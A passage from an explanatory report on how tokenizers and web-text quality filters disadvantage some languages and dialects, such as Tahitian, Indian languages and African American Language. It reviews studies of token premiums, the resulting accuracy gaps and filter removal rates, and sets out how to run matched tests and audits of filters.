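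Apostrophes cause a similar problem. In Tahitian, the ʻokina is a consonant, but people often type it as an apostrophe. Serval found that this breaks Tahitian words into many pieces, which helps explain why the Universal Declaration of Human Rights takes about 2.3 times as many tokens in Tahitian as in French. Unicode has a separate character for the ʻokina, which it classes as a letter, so a builder could convert apostrophes in Tahitian text to that character. The same conversion would be wrong in French, where the apostrophe in "l'eau" (the water) separates two words.

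Rules for splitting numbers also matter. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Other tokenizers make each digit a separate token. When Serval changed an early version of the French tokenizer to group digits by three, its saving over Mistral's tokenizer rose from 8.7% to 10.4%. Separating "l'" and similar French forms raised it only to 8.9%. Serval warns that grouping digits may harm arithmetic, which the tests didn't cover.

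Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, compared splitting rules and other tokenizer settings by training a small English model with each tokenizer. Some test tasks depended on meaning, such as judging whether two questions are equivalent, so spelling and dialect shouldn't affect the answer. Others depended on style, such as identifying a dialect or deciding whether two texts had the same author.

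The table shows the difference between the best and worst average scores for each setting, in points out of 100. The columns marked "usual options" leave out tokenizers with no splitting rule and those with only 500 entries.

| Setting | Meaning, all options | Meaning, usual options | Style, all options | Style, usual options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting rule | 8.3 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Vocabulary size | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
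| Tokenizer's training text | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Wegmann and colleagues conclude that the splitting rule matters most, though only by a small margin when the comparison is limited to the usual options. The best vocabulary size was 32,000 for meaning and 64,000 for style, perhaps because a larger vocabulary has room for less common spellings and regional words.

A tokenizer trained on tweets did as well on tasks that depend on meaning as tokenizers trained on Wikipedia or medical abstracts, and slightly better on tasks that depend on style. This is a reason to include informal writing in the tokenizer's training text, since it seems to do little harm to performance. Informal training text gives words such as "lmao" their own vocabulary entries, but "b4" ("before") can't get one if the splitting rule separates letters from digits. The models were small, and software generated the dialect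 examples from rules, so the results may not hold for large models or real dialect writing.

Builders can also let tokens cross spaces, which narrowed the gaps between languages in tests by Arnett and colleagues. But the researchers wonder whether such tokenizers could compress text too much, since a model does a fixed amount of computation per token and so would do less per word. They didn't train models to test this.

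### Reading bytes instead of learned tokens

Byte-level models such as ByT5 do not have to divide a limited vocabulary among languages. ByT5 needs only 259 entries, and these do not depend on how often each language's words appear in a training sample.

Bytes still favour some scripts, as ByT5's counts for Shan and Cantonese show. The English sentence "The weather is nice today, let's go for a walk in the park." takes 59 bytes. Its Chinese translation, "今天天气很好，我们去公园散步。", takes 45, because it has only 15 characters of three bytes each. Burmese characters also take three bytes each, but Burmese needs far more of them to express the same content. Arnett and colleagues give byte premiums of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.64 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan.

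The main benefit is tolerance of unusual spelling. A typo changes only one or two bytes, but it can make a standard tokenizer split the word into unrelated pieces. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, spelling and grammar errors in English reduced accuracy by 4% with ByT5's tokenizer, compared with an average of 11% across tokenizers. Typos and similar noise in other languages reduced it by 18% with ByT5's tokenizer and 21% on average. These gains are modest given how many more tokens ByT5's tokenizer needs for the same text. With it, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text, compared with 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2.

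Researchers have tried to make byte-level models fairer. Arnett and colleagues describe MYTE, which gives short codes to meaningful parts of words but needs a dictionary of those parts for each language. Another proposal replaces UTF-8 with an encoding that uses the same number of units for every character. That would remove the penalty for scripts that use three bytes per character, but some languages would still need more characters than others to express the same content.

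### Changing a tokenizer after training

Replacing a model's tokenizer requires some retraining because many entries in the new vocabulary stand for different strings, so the embeddings the model learned for the old entries no longer fit. Retraining takes computing time and may make the model worse.

Developers who build on an existing model therefore tend to keep its tokenizer. Sarvam-M, an Indian model based on one of Mistral's, produces the same token counts as the original, so it inherited the high token premium for Odia. Sarvam-30B avoids this premium by using its own tokenizer. Even developers who train from scratch often reuse a tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer.

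Adding entries to a trained model's vocabulary is an alternative that takes less computation. Churchill and Skiena tried it on Llama 3.2 1B without retraining. They found characters that the tokenizer splits into several tokens and gave each one a single new token, whose embedding was the average of the old tokens' embeddings. They then compared the model's internal representation of each sentence before and after the change using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

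| Language | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Chinese (traditional) | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 0.62 |

The average over 12 languages was 0.81. The method worked less well for some of the languages that most need it, and Churchill and Skiena caution that similarity may not predict performance on real tasks. When the model writes, it may also divide its probability between a new token and the old pieces, which could lead it to choose the wrong token. Using the new tokens only for input would avoid this, but users would still pay the full premium on the model's replies.

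Adding longer tokens doesn't necessarily close the gap either. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, and the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. The tokenizer that Serval designed for French and English from the start has a premium of 1.20.

### What a builder should state

Because the choice is so hard to reverse, a builder should state three things before training the model:

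- the languages, dialects and scripts that the tokenizer is meant to serve, including Latin-letter Hindi if users type that way
- the weight of each one in the tokenizer's training text, and whether it is based on web text, numbers of speakers or something else
- the highest token count the builder will accept for any of them, and the text used to measure it

The limit should be relative to a fixed count, such as the number of tokens o200k uses for the English version, so that a tokenizer can't look fair just because it handles English poorly. The test text should include messages as people type them, with accents encoded as separate characters, apostrophes used as letters and informal spellings.

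An average premium can't replace this limit. Across the 25 combinations of Indian language and script that Arimbur and colleagues tested, the median premium is 1.38 on Sarvam-1 and 1.53 on Sarvam-30B. A builder who compared only the medians would choose Sarvam-1, even though its premium is 7.41 for Urdu and 11.78 for Santali, while the highest premium on Sarvam-30B is 2.50.

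## Testing whether these steps cause worse model performance

A high token premium raises costs for a language's speakers whether or not the model answers them well. A filter that removes most pages in a dialect doesn't necessarily make the model worse at that dialect, since the model may learn enough from the remaining pages or from related text. Researchers can't tell from the corpus and tokenizer alone whether performance suffers, so they have to test the models.

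### What would show a cause

The strongest evidence comes from training two models that differ in only one step, such as a quality filter, and testing both on each group's language. If the performance gap between groups is larger in one model, and the difference exceeds the normal variation between training runs, the step caused the difference. Training every model twice is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models.

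A method that takes less compute is to change one step after the model has been trained, for example by splitting its input text differently. This shows how the step affects the model in use, but not how it affected training.

The weakest method checks whether existing models are less accurate in the languages that preprocessing handles worse. Languages also differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the result.

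### Accuracy gaps between standard English and AAL

Yang looked for the source of dialect gaps in finished models, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. Some pairs matched tweets in African American Language (AAL) with standard English versions written by people. Others matched standard English sentences with versions in five dialects produced by rule-based software. The rest were 1,200 reasoning problems, each in both standard English and AAL. A model that measures similarity in meaning scored the tweet pairs 0.92 on average, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts, so large differences in meaning are unlikely to explain the results.

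The differences in tokenization were small. Across seven tokenizers, the AAL tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard versions. The next table covers the rule-converted sentences. Its last column shows each model's perplexity on the dialect version divided by its perplexity on the standard version.

| Dialect | Tokens compared with standard English | Median perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
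| Singaporean English | Fewer | 4.92 |
| Indian English | Fewer | 3.99 |
| AAL | More | 3.13 |
| Appalachian English | More | 2.10 |
| Chicano English | More | 1.46 |

The models were worst at predicting the two dialects that needed fewer tokens than standard English, so token counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles a dialect. The ratios may be too high for real speech, because software can pack more dialect features into a sentence than a speaker would. For the AAL reasoning problems, the ratio was only 1.65.

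Yang then tested eight models on the reasoning problems, which cover mathematics, logic, algorithms and planning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when they reasoned step by step.

| Model | Standard English | AAL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
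| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |

All eight models had lower overall accuracy in AAL than in standard English, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. There were exceptions on individual tasks, such as Qwen 3 8B solving more planning problems in AAL. These results show that the models serve AAL speakers less well on this kind of problem, but not which processing step is responsible.

### Making models read one character at a time

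To test whether the tokenizer causes the accuracy gap, Yang gave nine models the reasoning problems in two forms, one split into the model's normal tokens and the other into single characters, which are also in the vocabulary. A tokenizer might normally treat "building" as one token and split "buildin'" into three, but both are eight tokens when split into characters. If uneven splitting causes the gap, it should shrink when the problems are split into characters.

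The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Yang also measured how uncertain the models were about each next token as they read a problem. Average uncertainty was higher for the AAL version in 93.0% of pairs, both with normal tokens and with characters, but the size of the difference changed inconsistently across models.

A simple classifier could also tell from the models' internal representations whether a problem was in AAL or standard English. It was right at least 99% of the time with normal tokens, and still right between 86% and 99.6% of the time with characters.

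AAL versions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.09 points, far more than random typos and changes of capitalisation did. Typos also break words into unusual pieces, so fragmentation alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop for AAL.

However, all nine models had learned from ordinary tokens. If a tokenizer splits AAL spellings into awkward pieces throughout training, the model may learn less about those words, and switching to characters afterwards can't make up for that. The experiment is good evidence that splitting at the time of use isn't the main cause of the accuracy gap. It can't show how large the gap would be in a model trained with another tokenizer, and a sample of nine models could easily miss a modest effect.

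Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of making a model. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the gap arises.

### What a model would learn from each version

Yang also examined how further training would change nine base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A text's gradient is the full set of adjustments to a model's parameters that would make the model predict that text better. If two texts would teach a model similar things, their gradients should point in similar directions. Yang used cosine similarity to measure how closely the directions matched.

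| Text compared with a problem in standard English | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A different problem in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same problem with about 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with about 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAL | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Training on a problem in standard English would change the model in a direction closer to that of an unrelated standard English problem than to that of the same problem in AAL. The models' average loss was also 0.56 nats per token higher on AAL. These results may mean that models learn less about AAL from standard English text than the shared vocabulary and grammar would suggest, in which case filtering out AAL would do more harm.

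But the gradients don't establish this. The unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and may share instructions and phrasing, which would raise their similarity. Alternating capitals changed the gradient even more than AAL did, so the measure responds strongly to any change in spelling or form. The gradients also come from models that had already finished their main training, presumably on mostly standard English, so they can't separate the effects of a filter from those of a web that contains little AAL.

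Part of the accuracy gap may come from training that happens after the pipeline. Developers often guide this training with reward models, which score a model's answers. Yang tested ten reward models on matched standard English and AAL versions of problems with the same correct answer. Eight had a statistically significant preference for one version, but the direction depended on the task. On average, they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and AAL for planning problems.

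### Token counts and accuracy in African languages

Token counts differ much more between languages than between English dialects, so tokenization could affect performance more across languages. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. For each of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a line relating a language's fertility (tokens per word) to the model's accuracy.

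All 50 lines sloped downwards, so accuracy was lower in languages with higher fertility. Twenty-four of the slopes were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after a correction for running many tests. The steepest was for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, where each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 18.5 points lower. The line for DeepSeek R1 on general facts was almost flat. The 50 results all come from the same small set of languages, so they are not independent confirmations.

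The main difficulty is that languages with high fertility also tend to have little training text. This scarcity raises a language's token count, but it also gives the model less text to learn from, which would lower its accuracy in that language even with a perfect tokenizer. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Fertility also depends on how much information a language puts into each word.

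Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that tokenization alone doesn't determine a model's accuracy. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model with essentially the same tokenizer, but R1 reasons at length before answering. On the African-language questions, V3 averaged 54.0% and R1 averaged 67.1%. The gap with English fell from 34 points to 23, even though the questions took about the same number of tokens. The remaining gap could come from the tokenizer, the shortage of training text in African languages, or both.

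### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Researchers can remove the confound by training models on the same language and text with different tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 159 models from three sets of such models. One was the set of 14 models by Altıntaş and colleagues, another came from *Tokenization Is More Than Compression* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2024), and Lopardo and colleagues trained the third.

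| Source of the models | Models analysed | Languages | Gap between best and worst average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altıntaş and colleagues | 14 | English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian, Farsi | 3.4 to 8.0 points, depending on the language |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 45 | English | 5.0 points |
| Lopardo and colleagues | 100 | English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic, Vietnamese | 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the language and model size |

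The choice of tokenizer can therefore change a model's performance by about as much as the gap between standard English and AAL that Yang measured. But it is hard to tell from the tokenizer alone which model will be better. Lopardo and colleagues tried 29 measures, including how compactly a tokenizer represents text. None reliably predicted test scores across tasks, languages and sets of models, and combining two measures barely helped.

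Their own models give the cleanest comparison for languages that are often short of text, because each language has separate models and the amount of text stays the same while the vocabulary changes. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, but vocabulary size had no significant overall relationship with performance. However, these models had at most 350 million parameters, and many small models scored close to chance on some tests.

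The researchers couldn't train an Amharic model of that size because FineWeb2 has less than 5% of the text the model would need. Amharic also has one of the highest premiums on OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, so it shows how a lack of training data can confound comparisons between languages.

### Why fewer tokens need not mean a better model

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether byte-pair encoding works well because it represents text in few tokens. According to Arnett and colleagues, the study found no relationship between token count and performance in English models. A possible reason is that more tokens let the model do more computation on the same text.

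*Unpacking Tokenization* (2024), by contrast, found that tokenizers that represented text in fewer tokens produced better models. It found a similar pattern in Turkish, and the link was stronger for smaller models and for tasks that involve writing text rather than classifying it.

Both results could be right if the best token length is in the middle. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 models of a type that let them set the average number of bytes per token. With a fixed computing budget, English models predicted text best at about four bytes per token and did worse with shorter or longer tokens. Reducing the number of tokens would then help when a tokenizer splits text too finely, make little difference near the best length and do harm beyond it.

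The best length differed between languages:

| Language | Best average length of a token |
|---|---|
| English | 3.7 bytes |
| French | 4.2 bytes |
| Arabic | 4.6 bytes |
| Vietnamese | 5.1 bytes |
| Russian | 5.7 bytes |
| Hindi | 8.1 bytes |

Limisiewicz and colleagues also added a meaningless byte after every real one in English text, and the best token length rose to 7.0 bytes. This suggests that the amount of information in each byte matters, which would help explain the high figure for Hindi, whose characters take three bytes each. In the three widely used multilingual tokenizers they checked, tokens were generally longer than the best length for English and Arabic but much too short for Vietnamese and Hindi.

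This is the best evidence here that high token counts can make models worse as well as more expensive. It is indirect because the main experiments used a separate model for each language and measured how well each model predicted text, rather than how well it answered questions.

Any comparison of tokenizers also depends on what the researchers hold fixed. Suppose one tokenizer needs twice as many tokens as another for the same Hindi text. A model using the first tokenizer will train on half as much Hindi if the number of tokens is fixed, or for twice as many steps if the text is fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues fixed the number of tokens because they considered unequal training time the bigger problem. Their comparison therefore includes the benefit of fitting more text into the same token budget, which is realistic but makes it harder to isolate the effect of how words are split.

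### Models trained with and without a filter

Earlier matched training supports the idea that filtering choices affect the finished model. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that content filters, the age of documents and the choice of sources all significantly affected a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, reduced these effects but didn't remove them, so a developer can't assume that later training will repair the damage from a bad filter.

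Researchers disagree about how much filters help. The experiments behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu found large gains on standard tests, but *Register Always Matters* (2025) calls it an open question whether, and in which cases, quality filtering improves models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on unfiltered Common Crawl text and on several filtered versions, including one filtered only by a threshold on a fastText English score and the full DCLM corpus. With enough training computation, the model trained on unfiltered text predicted text better than those trained on any of the filtered versions.

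This weakens the case for strict filters in large training runs, because a filter that helps a small, briefly trained model may limit the performance of a larger one. But it doesn't show that speakers of minority dialects would benefit most from unfiltered text, because an overall prediction score mostly reflects the common varieties of a language and could improve while predictions for a minority dialect stayed the same.

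No one seems to have trained models with and without a filter and published tests of how well they answer questions in a dialect. The model trained on plain FineWeb predicted AAL tweets better than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, but this may only be because the FineWeb-Edu filter removes informal writing in general. When Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb2, filtering helped in Swahili and Telugu, but both have far more web text than most languages in the corpus. Such tests also seem to be missing for the smallest languages.

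The closest experiment on a regional variety removed whole genres rather than using a filter. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained existing models further on text from Québec, then left out one genre at a time and repeated the others to keep the amount of training equal. Accuracy on a test of Québec expressions fell from 33.7% to 28.3% without literary text, but didn't change without Wikipedia, which supplied twice as much text. Scores on a test of Québec grammar stayed within a point of each other throughout.

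The result matters for filters because many use Wikipedia as the model of good writing, and GPT-3's filter gave low scores to prize-winning poetry and plays. Such filters could discard the text that teaches a model the most about a regional variety. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* found that formal text did the most to teach regional expressions, which also casts some doubt on the idea that models mainly need chat and forum posts to learn dialects. However, Québec French has a substantial published literature, which many dialects lack.

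### How to run a matched test

A builder can fill part of this gap without training a large model. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) is a useful template, although it studies translated text rather than filters. Kunz trained 125-million-parameter models with the same tokenizer on equal amounts of English text, some of it originally English and the rest machine-translated from 24 languages. The tests included pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical.

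| Training text | Grammar score with 100 megabytes | Grammar score with 1 gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 67.1% | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 67.7% | 74.4% |
| Translated from Arabic | 65.1% | 70.9% |

The model trained on translations from Swedish scored slightly higher than the one trained on original English with 100 megabytes of training data, but lower with a gigabyte. Testing at a single data size can therefore be misleading, especially when the differences are small.

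To test a filter in this way, a builder should train one model on text from before the filter and another on text from after it, with the same tokenizer and the same amount of text. Each version needs several training runs with different random starting points. The builder should then test both models on parallel text in the standard variety and the dialect, and calculate:

change in gap = (S₁ − D₁) − (S₀ − D₀)

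S and D are the scores on the standard and dialect versions. Subscript 1 means with the filter and 0 means without it. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Standard variety | Dialect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| With the filter | 66 | 57 | 9 |

Here the filter improves the model for both groups but widens the gap by four points. The results should include both the dialect score and the gap, since a builder who looked at only one would miss either the harm or the improvement. Testing a looser threshold would show whether the builder can keep most of the improvement with a smaller gap.

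Comparing models trained on equal amounts of filtered and unfiltered text shows whether the filter selects better text, but not whether having less text makes the model worse. For a small language, the builder should run a second comparison in which one model trains on all the filtered text and the other on all the unfiltered text, with the same total computation. If the model trained on filtered text does better in the first comparison and worse in the second, the filter is choosing good pages but removing too many.

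## Auditing whose text the filters remove

An audit of removal rates takes much less computing power than training matched models, because it needs only the filters and some text from each group. It shows whose writing the pipeline discards and at which step, but it doesn't measure how the finished model will perform.

### The audit step by step

1. **Choose the groups.** They should come from the people who will use the model. The auditor should pair each one with a reference group before looking at any results, because the largest gap among fifty comparisons may well be due to chance.
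2. **Find text from each group.** It has to come from before the first filter, since a finished corpus no longer contains the pages that the filters removed.
3. **Run each filter alone.** Every filter should receive all the text, with the same version and threshold as in the pipeline. This shows which filters treat the groups differently.
4. **Run all the filters in order.** This gives each group's total loss.
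5. **Compare similar pages.** Groups write about different subjects and at different lengths, so the auditor should also compare removal rates within each topic and range of lengths.
6. **Read samples.** People who know the group's language should read some of the pages that each filter removed and some that it kept.

A thousand pages per group are enough to measure a removal rate of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The pages should come from different websites, because pages from the same site tend to be kept or removed together.

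### How gaps add up across filters

Suppose three filters each keep 90% of one group's pages and 80% of another's.

| Filters applied | First group's pages left | Second group's pages left |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 80% |
| Two | 81% | 64% |
| Three | 73% | 51% |

A gap of 10 points after one filter grows to 22 points after three. This assumes that the filters are independent, so a page that passes one is as likely as any other to pass the next. Real filters often overlap. If all three reject exactly the same pages, 90% and 80% remain, and if they never reject the same page, 70% and 40% remain. The separate removal rates are therefore not enough to calculate the total loss, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

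Two filters can also shift a group's share of the text in opposite directions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on English web text that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its good examples removed 33.1% of the women's mentions and 44.6% of the men's. If these two filters were independent, about 64% of the women's mentions and 54% of the men's would survive both. An auditor who tested only the word list would conclude that the pipeline reduces women's share of these mentions, although the two filters together increase it.

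### Which differences to report

A ratio of removal rates can mislead when a filter removes very little or almost everything. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Removed, group A | Removed, group B | Left, group A | Left, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 2% | 4% | 98% | 96% |
| Strict filter | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% |

The loose filter removes group B's pages at twice the rate of group A's, but this hardly changes the corpus. The strict filter removes the two groups' pages at similar rates, but the share left is half as large for group B as for group A. An audit should report both the share removed and the share left.

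Groups that write about different topics can lose different shares of their pages even when a filter treats them alike within each topic. Suppose a filter removes 40% of shop pages and 20% of blog posts, regardless of who wrote them. A group whose pages are 80% shop pages and 20% blog posts loses 36% of them, while a group with the opposite mix loses 24%.

The first group still loses more text, so the auditor should report the overall gap as well as the gap within topics, because the remedy depends on both. If the gap disappears within topics, the builder should look at why the filter rejects shop pages. If it remains, the cause may be dialect, spelling or the mixing of languages. Similarly, a minimum word count may treat all short pages alike, but it still removes more text from a group that mostly writes short posts.

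### What AboutMe found about websites and their creators

The hardest part of an audit is usually finding out who wrote a web page. *AboutMe* used what people and organisations write about themselves. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and took one other page at random from each site. They then used programs to determine from the "about" pages each site's topic, whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation, the person's occupation and the country.

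The researchers ran ten filters on the other pages: four English identifiers, four quality classifiers trained on different examples of good text, a Wikipedia-based perplexity filter and Gopher's rules. These filters were common at the time, but the audit predates the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. For the filters that give scores, the researchers mostly compared removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with keeping only the highest-scoring 10%. They applied Gopher's rules with the original thresholds.

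| Pages from | Removed by Gopher's rules |
|---|---|
| Fashion websites | 47% |
| Legal websites | 19% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Organisations | 28.3% |
| Individuals | 25.9% |

Topic and occupation affected the filters' scores much more than location did. Pages on the topics the filters scored lowest often listed products or relied on pictures, so they contained little continuous prose.

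Location mattered more for some English identifiers. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page tied to Eastern Asia as one tied to Northern Europe. But it removed only 5.2% of all pages, so most pages from even the worst-affected regions probably remained. Part of the gap came from topic, since 29.2% of Eastern Asian sites were in a low-scoring category about manufacturing and equipment. Even after the researchers accounted for topic, length and several other factors, pages from Asia scored lowest of any continent on all four English identifiers.

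The researchers read passages that the identifiers had labelled as non-English and found two causes for the label. Some passages were in English but full of names of products, people and places. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or included translations. The audit may understate these losses because its starting collection excluded English pages that fastText had given an English score of 0.5 or lower.

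Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all four quality classifiers and the perplexity filter. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, so prestige accounts for only about 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. The prestige ratings came from a US survey and may not fit other countries.

Every filter favoured individuals over organisations overall, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. This is partly because many organisations run online shops. But even within the same topic, individuals usually scored higher on every scoring filter except the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites.

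The researchers also found no reliable link between a country's national income and its scores. Three filters showed a weak relationship, but it was no longer significant without China, which has a very large economy and whose pages often scored lowest. The study of school newspapers found higher scores for schools in richer areas, but it compared neighbourhoods within one country, so the two results don't conflict.

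*AboutMe* also shows why an audit should use the pipeline's real threshold. With a replica of GPT-3's classifier, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages removed 16% of pages in the blogging category, while keeping only the highest-scoring 10% kept 16% of them. An unusually large share of blogs had very high or very low scores, so they lost more than average under the loose cut-off and less under the strict one, which average scores would not show.

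### How much African American Language is left

Deas and colleagues used a detector to estimate how many pages in finished corpora were in African American Language (AAL). Their detector was the census-based model that other researchers had used to audit C4. The table shows the share of pages for which AAL was the most likely label.

| Corpus | Pages labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
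| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The figures for RedPajama-v2, FineWeb and DCLM come from samples. The RedPajama-v2 figure is especially uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The researchers treated FineWeb-Edu as a comparison because its makers deliberately selected educational text, so their headline minimum is 0.007%, for the first RedPajama.

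These shares alone don't show what the filters removed, since the web may contain little AAL to begin with. RedPajama-v2 has relatively light filtering and still has a very small share. But when one corpus is a filtered version of another, an auditor can estimate the filter's effect without seeing the removed pages:

relative survival = group's share after the filter / group's share before it

The share of pages labelled African American Language (AAL) in FineWeb-Edu, divided by their share in FineWeb, is 0.0009 / 0.03, or 0.03. A page labelled AAL was about one-thirtieth as likely as the average FineWeb page to pass the educational filter. Dialect can't explain the whole difference, because many of the labelled pages contain song lyrics or search terms, which the filter would reject whoever wrote them.

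The researchers found that 13 of 16 filters favoured mainstream white English over African American Language (AAL), based on average scores for pages from RedPajama-v2. Those averages don't show how many AAL pages each filter would remove at its usual threshold.

A second test compared AAL from interviews, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the interviews over both other sources, and 12 favoured the tweets over the lyrics. Genre and length may therefore matter as well as dialect. On average, the lyrics were more than 20 times as long as the tweets. Interview transcripts are rare online, so favouring them does little to bring everyday AAL into a corpus.

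### What the surviving text is like

Text labelled as AAL may not represent how AAL speakers write. Three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 texts that the detector had labelled as AAL, most of them from the finished version of C4. They judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those texts seemed to be machine-generated. Others were social media posts by companies imitating AAL, or forum posts that exaggerated it.

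About 12% of the C4 pages labelled AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but a model that learned AAL mainly from them would have few examples of ordinary conversation. The annotators judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes. This figure is much less certain, because they agreed with one another on stereotypes no more often than expected by chance.

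C4's word list reduced the amount of AAL and changed which grammatical features were most common in what remained. Deas and colleagues used a program to detect 17 grammatical features before and after this step. All of them became rarer, but by different amounts, which changed the order of the most common features. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but was much less prominent afterwards. Because some features are more common in particular regions and social classes, the researchers suggest that the list may have affected some AAL speakers, such as Southern or working-class speakers, more than others.

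An audit that measures only the total share of AAL would miss these differences. Keeping more lyrics, and more adverts that imitate AAL, would raise the share without adding much natural AAL.

### When the group labels are wrong

The same annotators checked how often the detector was right. The detector gives each page a probability of being in AAL, and the next table groups the C4 pages by that probability.

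| Probability from the detector | Pages in C4 | Pages where annotators found AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector for African American Language (AAL) was least accurate on the pages it scored as most likely to be AAL. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. The detector was trained on the words in tweets, so a page made up almost entirely of such names can score higher than ordinary AAL prose.

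This weakens the result for the 16 filters, because that test used pages with a probability of at least 0.8. If the detector did as badly on RedPajama-v2 as on C4, most of the "AAL" pages in the comparison had no AAL features.

Wrong labels can hide a large gap. Suppose that only 30% of the texts labelled as a group's really belong to it. A filter removes 40% of the group's own texts and 10% of everyone else's, including the mislabelled ones. The audit then measures:

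0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%

The true gap is 30 percentage points, but the audit finds a gap of only nine.

Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose a filter removes 40% of a group's texts, but 70% of the texts labelled as the group's are actually keyword lists, and the filter removes 60% of those. The audit then measures a removal rate of 54% for the group. An auditor therefore can't assume that a noisy detector understates the gap.

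The best remedy is to have speakers check a random sample of the labelled texts, taken before filtering. If they read 1,000 texts and find that 300 belong to the group, the auditor can calculate the removal rate from those 300 alone. If the true rate is 40%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5.5 percentage points. The speakers should not know which texts the filter removed, since this could influence their judgment.

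An auditor who checks only the texts that a detector labelled as a group's writing will overlook any of that group's writing the detector missed. The missed writing may be closer to the standard variety, so filters may remove less of it. The auditor should also check some unlabelled texts, or use a second method to find the group's writing.

### Four ways to link text to a group

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy |
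|---|---|---|
| Dialect detector | Varies greatly with the kind of text | Guesses something writers may not have chosen to reveal |
| Self-description | Good for clearly stated facts, but misses people who don't state them | Uses public statements for a purpose their writers didn't expect |
| Location | Fairly good for countries, poor as a guide to dialect | Low risk for whole countries, higher for small places |
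| Donated text | High, because writers state their own group | Allows consent, but members of small groups may be identifiable |

Dialect detectors can label millions of pages, and some work well on the kind of text they were tested on. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) built one that compares how often short phrases occur in American and British books. It correctly labeled 93% of 1,500 news passages, but news is much tidier than most web text.

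In counts of spelling pairs such as "color" and "colour", the American forms were more common in all six training corpora examined. In C4, American spellings had an average share of 75%. The filters may not be the cause, since Americans may write more of the English web. Counting the same pairs before and after each filter would show whether the pipeline adds to the imbalance.

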